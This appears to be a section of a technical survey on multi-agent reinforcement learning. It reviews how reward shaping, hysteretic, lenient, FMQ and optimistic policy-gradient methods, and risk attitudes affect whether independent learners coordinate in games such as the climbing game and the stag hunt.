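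The same property limits what shaping can do about the penalty. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change the gap between lifting and staying still, or p*. It can only bring the robots to the box sooner, or together more often. That may help them find the good equilibrium, but it may also give them more chances to fail while their partners are still acting at random. *SAT-MARL* notes that shaping can make performance better or worse.

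A designer can keep the same equilibria and still lower p*. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in tasks without random events, new rewards keep the same equilibria if they rank outcomes in the same order as the old ones. Cutting the private penalty in the box task from 3 to 0.1 keeps the order, because a joint lift is still best and a lone lift still worst. Both equilibria therefore remain, but p* falls sharply, so the new rewards can still make agents reckless.

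One safeguard is to judge every change to the rewards by how well the agents then do on the original task. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) does this with rewards written by a language model for teams in Overcooked, a cooking game. Agents trained with the new rewards scored higher on the original reward in all four kitchens, including one where agents trained on the original reward alone had failed to learn.

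A penalty can change agents' behaviour without improving their performance on the original task. *Coordination Matters* (2026) penalised agents for trying to take a task that another agent then won. Conflicts fell by 22% with one learning method, 12% with QMIX and 4% with independent Q-learning, but the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4% with all three.

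## Changing how agents learn from failed attempts

A designer who can't change the rewards can still change how much an agent learns from each one. If a robot lifts while its partner stands still, the attempt fails even though lifting could succeed with the partner's help. An independent learner can't tell whether its partner caused a failure, so several learning rules give bad results less weight than good ones. These rules don't require information about the partner's action, unlike Claus and Boutilier's optimistic rules, or AVGM during training.

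### Remembering only the best result

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, ignores bad results altogether. For a single decision, the rule is

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r).

If a joint lift earns a reward of 1, the value of lifting rises to 1 after the first success and stays there, no matter how many lone attempts follow.

This isn't enough if there are several best outcomes, as in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where both agents must choose A or both must choose C. The method therefore adds a second rule, under which an agent keeps its chosen action until another action has a higher value. If two agents first score 10 by both choosing A, they commit to A in that round. If they later score 10 with C, its value only equals A's, so neither switches.

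Matignon and colleagues explain that distributed Q-learning provably finds the best joint behaviour in tasks without random events. In their tests, it succeeded in every trial of the climbing game and of the penalty game with a penalty of −100. But in a version of the climbing game with a random reward of 14 or 0, the occasional 14 misled the agents, and they succeeded in only 7% of trials.

### Different rates for good and bad news

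Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, lets bad results count, but more slowly. It uses a learning rate α for good news and a smaller rate β for bad news:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a),

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a).

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, the reward for a joint lift is 1, the shared penalty is 0.3, and the partner lifts one time in six. The value of lifting settles where the average upward step equals the average downward step:

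(1/6) × 0.1 × (1 − Q) = (5/6) × 0.01 × (Q + 0.3).

This gives lifting an estimated value of Q = 0.57, although its true average is −0.083. The same calculation gives laziness −0.006, compared with a true average of −0.05. An ordinary learner would prefer laziness here, but a hysteretic learner prefers lifting. If its partner learns the same way, both soon lift more often, and the value of lifting rises towards 1.

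In effect, the rule multiplies the odds of success by α/β. The real odds of a joint lift are 1 to 5, but the robot learns as if they were 10 to 5, or two chances in three. For a private penalty P, lifting then beats staying still when the partner's chance of lifting exceeds

βP / (αR + βP).

With a reward of 1 and a private penalty of 3, these learning rates cut the threshold from 75% to 23%. In the penalty game, they move the break-even penalty against a random partner from −8 to −80.

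The optimism also applies to bad luck that has nothing to do with a partner. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut on its own, with one chance in six of gaining 1 and five in six of losing 0.3. The shortcut will always lose 0.083 on average, but a hysteretic learner also values it at 0.57. It would choose the shortcut even over a certain reward of 0.5.

Matignon and colleagues tested how much this matters in a hunt on a 10 × 10 grid. To capture the prey, one predator had to move onto it while a second stood beside it for support. Each capture earned a reward of 10, and each unsupported attack or collision brought a penalty of 50. The prey moved at random, and the predators' moves sometimes didn't go as intended. After training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per trial and incurred 3.3 penalties, for a return of roughly 230. Distributed Q-learners made about 25 captures and incurred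 6.1 penalties, for a return of roughly −55, which is worse than if they had never attacked. Ordinary Q-learners incurred the fewest penalties but also made the fewest captures.

Matignon and colleagues note that agents need to be more optimistic when their partners explore more, which makes β hard to tune separately from the exploration rate. In their penalty game for larger groups, with a randomly varying safe reward, hysteretic learners reached a best outcome in 98% of trials with three agents, but in 14% with four and 56% with five.

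### Counting how often the best result occurs

An agent can also check how regularly its best result occurs. The frequency maximum Q-value heuristic, or FMQ, chooses actions by the score

Q(a) + c × F(a) × M(a),

where M(a) is the highest reward the action has brought, F(a) is how often it has brought that reward, and c is a weight.

With c at 10 and a partner choosing at random, FMQ scores A at 30.3, B at 17.7 and C at 18.3 in the climbing game, whereas an ordinary learner would rank A last. The scores stay the same if both agents choosing B gives 14 or 0 instead of a steady 7, because the best result is twice as large but half as frequent. FMQ therefore avoids the mistake that distributed Q-learning makes in this game.

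Matignon and colleagues' own version, recursive FMQ, scores an action by

(1 − F) × average reward + F × best reward.

Against the partner who lifts one time in six, lifting scores 0.097 and laziness −0.008, so the robot lifts. The solo shortcut also scores 0.097 at this stage. But if the partner learns to lift every time, both F and the score for lifting rise to 1, while the shortcut stays at 0.097 because training can't improve its odds.

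Recursive FMQ solved the climbing game in every trial when one reward was random and in 58% of trials when all the rewards were random. Hysteretic learners solved it in 82% and 0% of trials, respectively. Recursive FMQ works only for single decisions, but a later method called SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral") extends the idea to tasks with many steps.

### Leniency that wears off

Lenient learners at first forgive nearly every bad result, then gradually become stricter. The reasoning is that partners make most of their mistakes early in training, so a later bad result is more likely to be caused by the action itself.

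Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give each action its own temperature T. It starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the agent takes that action. Good results always update the action's value at the usual rate. A bad result does so only with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where the setting θ controls how slowly leniency fades. The next table follows from this rule with θ at 1. Its last column is the level towards which the value of lifting moves if the partner never lifts more than one time in six.

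| Times the agent has lifted | Temperature | Chance that a bad result counts | Value of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2% | 0.88 |
| 321 | 10 | 10% | 0.58 |
| 642 | 2 | 39% | 0.14 |
| 780 | 1 | 63% | 0.01 |
| Many more | Near 0 | Nearly 100% | −0.08 |

If the partner learns to lift before the leniency runs out, the robot's estimate of the value of lifting stays high. If it doesn't, the robot eventually learns the true average value of lifting. The estimated value of the solo shortcut also falls to its true average as the leniency runs out, so a lenient learner overvalues the shortcut only for a while.

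Wei and Luke compared their method with six others on twelve games, using 10,000 runs for each. Here are the success rates in three versions of the climbing game and in a game where chance affects which situation comes next.

| | Ordinary Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | FMQ | SOoN | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, fixed rewards | 17% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.99% |
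| Climbing, one random reward | 18% | 28% | 75% | 99% | 99.95% | 99% |
| Climbing, all rewards random | 18% | 39% | 26% | 39% | 87% | 90% |
| Random changes of situation | 53% | 23% | 27% | – | 52% | 73% |

In the last game, distributed and hysteretic learners did worse than ordinary ones, so permanent optimism can do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

Wei and Luke got these results after tuning every method for every game. Their own method needed few adjustments, but they set θ, which controls leniency, to 10 million in the climbing game with fixed rewards, 1,000 with one random reward and 10 with all rewards random. At 10 million, the agent forgives practically every bad result throughout training. The best amount of leniency thus depended on how random the rewards were, which a designer may not know in advance.

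A lenient learner's starting estimates also matter, because it ignores most results below its current estimate and so can't quickly correct one that is too high. In the climbing game, Wei and Luke's learners did much worse when the starting values were above about 10.

### Discarding failed episodes

In tasks with many steps, agents can stop being lenient at different times in different situations. Palmer and colleagues tested this in a simulation where two firefighters each choose equipment and then put out a fire together. The payoffs resemble those of the climbing game. Two explosive devices earn 0.8, two extinguishers 0.6 and two fire blankets 0.4, while an explosive device combined with an extinguisher earns −1. In a harder version, two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of episodes and nothing in the rest.

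Lenient learners keep a separate temperature for each combination of situation and action, and this task has millions of combinations. If the temperatures fell quickly, the agents became strict while they were still failing to coordinate, and learned to avoid the explosives. If the temperatures fell slowly, the agents had still not settled after 10,000 episodes. When Palmer and colleagues reduced the number of places from which the agents could reach the fire, lenient learners coordinated on the explosives much sooner.

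With their own method, negative update intervals, the agent evaluates each episode by its total reward. For each type of equipment, it keeps a range of rewards that it treats as signs of successful coordination. The upper limit is the best reward so far, and the lower limit starts there and falls gradually, but only after episodes that come close to the best. The agent learns from an episode only if its reward is above the lower limit and not unusually low compared with recent results for that equipment. It therefore never stores penalties for mismatched equipment in its memory, but it does eventually store the ordinary variation in rewards for a good match.

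Agents using this method mostly settled on the explosives, whether the rewards were fixed or random. When the rewards for extinguishers were random, an occasional reward of 1 drew the agents away from the explosives at first, but they later returned. A few runs failed when all the rewards were random and the agents could not see each other while choosing equipment. Hysteretic learners that learned half as fast from bad news as from good news also learned to use explosives when rewards were fixed, but random rewards drew some of them to other equipment.

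The method needs two things that many tasks don't provide: a penalty for failing to coordinate that is lower than any reward for coordinating, and a label for each choice that matters, such as which equipment the agent picked up. The agent could also misjudge the solo shortcut, because until the lower limit had fallen to −0.3, it would discard the shortcut's losses as if a partner had caused them.

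Letting agents see each other's choices made the problem easier without changing the learning rule, because an agent that saw its partner pick up explosives no longer had to guess its partner's choice. Even weakly optimistic hysteretic learners then often learned to use the explosives, which they almost never did when they could not see each other's choices.

### Optimism in policy-gradient methods

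Policy-gradient methods adjust an action's probability according to its advantage, the difference between the actual and expected reward. Zhao and colleagues made MAPPO optimistic by replacing every negative advantage with zero, which can take one line of code.

If two robots choose at random among six actions, with a reward of 1 and a shared penalty of 0.3, the team's expected reward is −0.056.

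| | Average advantage | Average with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | −0.028 | 0.176 |
| Any lazy action | 0.006 | 0.046 |

Ordinary training makes lifting less likely, and the optimistic version makes it more likely. Zhao and colleagues also allow a compromise that keeps a fraction η of each negative advantage. In this example, training favours lifting whenever η is below about 0.8, so negative advantages need to shrink by only about a fifth.

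The optimistic version found the best outcomes in the penalty and climbing games, where MAPPO had failed. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on Overcooked and on simulated robots whose joints were controlled by separate agents. It beat strong existing methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. More optimism generally helped. The main weakness of optimistic learning is its handling of random rewards, which they left to future work. They also prove that training with an idealised version of their method would not move agents away from the best joint behaviour, but they do not prove that agents would reach it.

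Optimism has been less successful in deep Q-learning, where neural networks estimate the action values. These networks already tend to overestimate, and Zhao and colleagues found that optimistic updates can make this worse. Zhu and colleagues proposed a more selective form of optimism called MaxMax Q-learning. An agent considers several situations that might follow its action and learns from the one with the highest value, as if its partners would help to bring it about. They report that this often beats existing methods. But if the next situation depends on chance, the agent's partners may be unable to bring about the best one.

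Other methods try to change what the agents attempt together. One gives each agent a bonus for actions the team has rarely tried in combination with the choices of the agents before it. Zhao and colleagues point out that this requires counting visits, which is hard in large tasks or with continuous movements. The bonus can lead to the first joint lift, but an agent that keeps averaging successes with failures may still stop lifting once the bonus fades.

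"Negotiated Reasoning" (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which agents adjust their intended actions to one another before they act. Each robot then evaluates lifting based on what its partner is about to do instead of the partner's past mistakes. Sheng and colleagues prove that this avoids relative overgeneralisation if the agents' predictions about one another are consistent with how they behave. The proof applies to an idealised learning process, which the neural-network version only approximates.

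### Attitudes to risk

Learners that discount bad results behave as if they liked risk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make this connection precise. In place of the average reward, they score an action by

(1/β) × log(average of e^(βr)).

This gives more weight to high rewards as β grows, and approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero. Here β measures the robot's appetite for risk, not a learning rate. When β is 1 and the partner lifts one time in six, lifting scores 0.068 and laziness scores −0.044, so the robot lifts.

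In principle, the full method of Zhang and colleagues can avoid overvaluing the solo shortcut, because it is optimistic about the agents' choices but uses ordinary averages for random changes in the surroundings. The version in which each agent learns separately loses this distinction, since an agent that sees only its own rewards can't tell whether they vary because of other agents' choices or because of chance. This version is derived for tasks where the next situation isn't random.

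In a small grid task where near misses carried a penalty of 10, agents using the optimistic method reached the best outcome, while ordinary learners mostly stayed at a safer one. The benefit was much smaller in a task where two agents tilted a table to keep a ball centred. The best of three optimistic settings averaged 169.2 over ten runs, against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. With so few runs, the lead over hysteretic learning could be due to chance.

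#### Risk aversion

Risk-averse learners prefer steady rewards, so they usually choose the safe action. In the stag hunt from *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and kept most of their return when a partner behaved erratically. With this game's payoffs, p* is exactly one-half, so even slight risk aversion favours hare against a random partner.

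This kind of robustness partly depends on how the paper measures it, which is by comparing each pair's return with the same pair's return when nothing goes wrong. Hare hunters cope well with an unreliable partner because they don't need a partner to catch hares. The stag hunters started with about three times the return, so they could lose up to about two-thirds of it and still earn at least as much as the hare hunters.

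The paper's results in Overcooked are stronger evidence, because the two cooks must work together closely. The partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, whatever the situation. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while less risk-averse agents and those trained to play a Nash equilibrium kept less than 40%. When both cooks behaved normally, moderate risk aversion reduced returns only slightly.

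In a stag hunt, risk aversion also raises the critical probability, but the formula that Ganguly and colleagues give for the size of the effect appears to contain an error. Write L for the payoff for hunting alone, S for the safe payoff and Δ for the joint payoff minus L. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting averages L + qΔ, with a standard deviation of Δ√(q(1 − q)). An agent that subtracts β standard deviations from the average hunts if

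L + qΔ − βΔ√(q(1 − q)) > S.

Subtracting L and dividing by Δ gives

q − β√(q(1 − q)) > p*.

For small β, the threshold is therefore about p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)). Ganguly and colleagues divide the second term by Δ again, which must be wrong because the threshold would then depend on whether the same payoffs were counted in dollars or cents. In their game with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, an agent with β = 1 should hunt only if its partner is at least 94% likely to hunt, but their formula gives 75%. Risk aversion therefore harms cooperation even more than they state.

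### Finding cooperation and keeping it

A team that has found the best outcome can later lose it. Wei and Luke describe a run of the climbing game, with all rewards random, in which both agents preferred the best action by about round 2,000. By then they were no longer very lenient, but they still explored. A series of mismatches lowered their estimates of the best action's value, and around round 2,500 they abandoned it for the safe one.

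One remedy is for agents to stop exploring before their leniency runs out. When an agent's average temperature falls below 2, it switches to always taking its highest-valued action. At that temperature it still ignores about 61% of bad results, which protects it from a partner that is still exploring. Switching at about 2 greatly reduced the number of runs in which agents lost the best outcome. It didn't prevent every loss, because agents don't all switch at the same time, and a few very bad results can still lower the value an agent assigns to a good action.

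Hysteretic learning can help agents maintain cooperation as well as discover it. Suppose two robots have learned to lift together, with a reward of 1 and a private penalty of 3, but one starts failing to lift 30% of the time. Lifting now earns its partner an average of −0.2, so an ordinary learner eventually stops. With the learning rates used earlier, a hysteretic learner still values lifting at 0.84 and continues. This preserves cooperation if the lapses are temporary, but if they are permanent, the learner keeps losing an average of 0.2 per attempt.

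#### Damping the updates

Ganguly and colleagues propose a method intended specifically to keep cooperation. The agent keeps a running estimate of how often its partner hunts stag. After hunting stag itself, it multiplies its update by

1 / (1 + βv),

where v is q(1 − q), calculated from that estimate. The updates shrink most when the partner is least predictable, and updates after hunting hare keep their full size. With β at 1 and a partner that hunts half the time, the agent learns from stag hunts at 80% of the normal strength. Unlike hysteretic learning, this weakens good news as much as bad.

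Whether it helps depends on how well the agent has been doing. A policy-gradient learner compares each reward with a baseline b, its recent average reward. With damping, hunting stag gains ground over hare if

(L + qΔ − b) / (1 + βv) > S − b.

Rearranging gives

q > p* + βv(S − b)/Δ.

The threshold falls below p* only if b is above the safe payoff, which requires the agents to be cooperating fairly often already. In the game with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and β at 1, the threshold falls to 65% for an agent that has recently averaged 4, stays at 70% for one that has been hunting hare and averaging 2, and rises to 74% for one that has averaged 0 after many failed hunts. Damping can therefore protect existing cooperation, but it doesn't help a pair stuck at the safe outcome, and it makes recovery harder after repeated failures.

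Ganguly and colleagues' formula omits the baseline and predicts a lower threshold in every stag hunt. It gives 68% for this game, but they list 58%.

In the main experiment, an agent trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent whose chance of hunting stag changed at random from step to step. With β at 1, which damps the updates, the agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time, even when the experimenters added heavy noise. Ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time without the added noise and 75% with it. With β at −1, which amplifies the updates, the agent settled on hare.

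Hunting stag may not have been the right response. The random draws favoured neither action, so the opponent should have hunted stag about half the time. In the game with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, always hunting stag against such an opponent would earn 0 on average, while hunting hare would earn 2. The opponent also wasn't learning, so the agent's persistence couldn't make it cooperate more. Ganguly and colleagues argue that hysteretic and lenient learners are poor at maintaining cooperation, but they compared their method only with PPO.

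A further experiment seems to contradict the main one. It varied how often the partner behaved erratically, from never to 40% of the time. At 40%, agents with β at 1 or 2 ended up hunting only about half the time, while agents with β at 0 or −1 hunted more than 90% of the time. Ganguly and colleagues call agents with β at 1 risk-seeking in the main experiment and risk-averse in this one. They may have applied β to the returns in this experiment instead of the updates, in which case the drop in hunting would support their argument against risk aversion. If they applied it to the updates, their method failed under the heavy noise it was designed to withstand.
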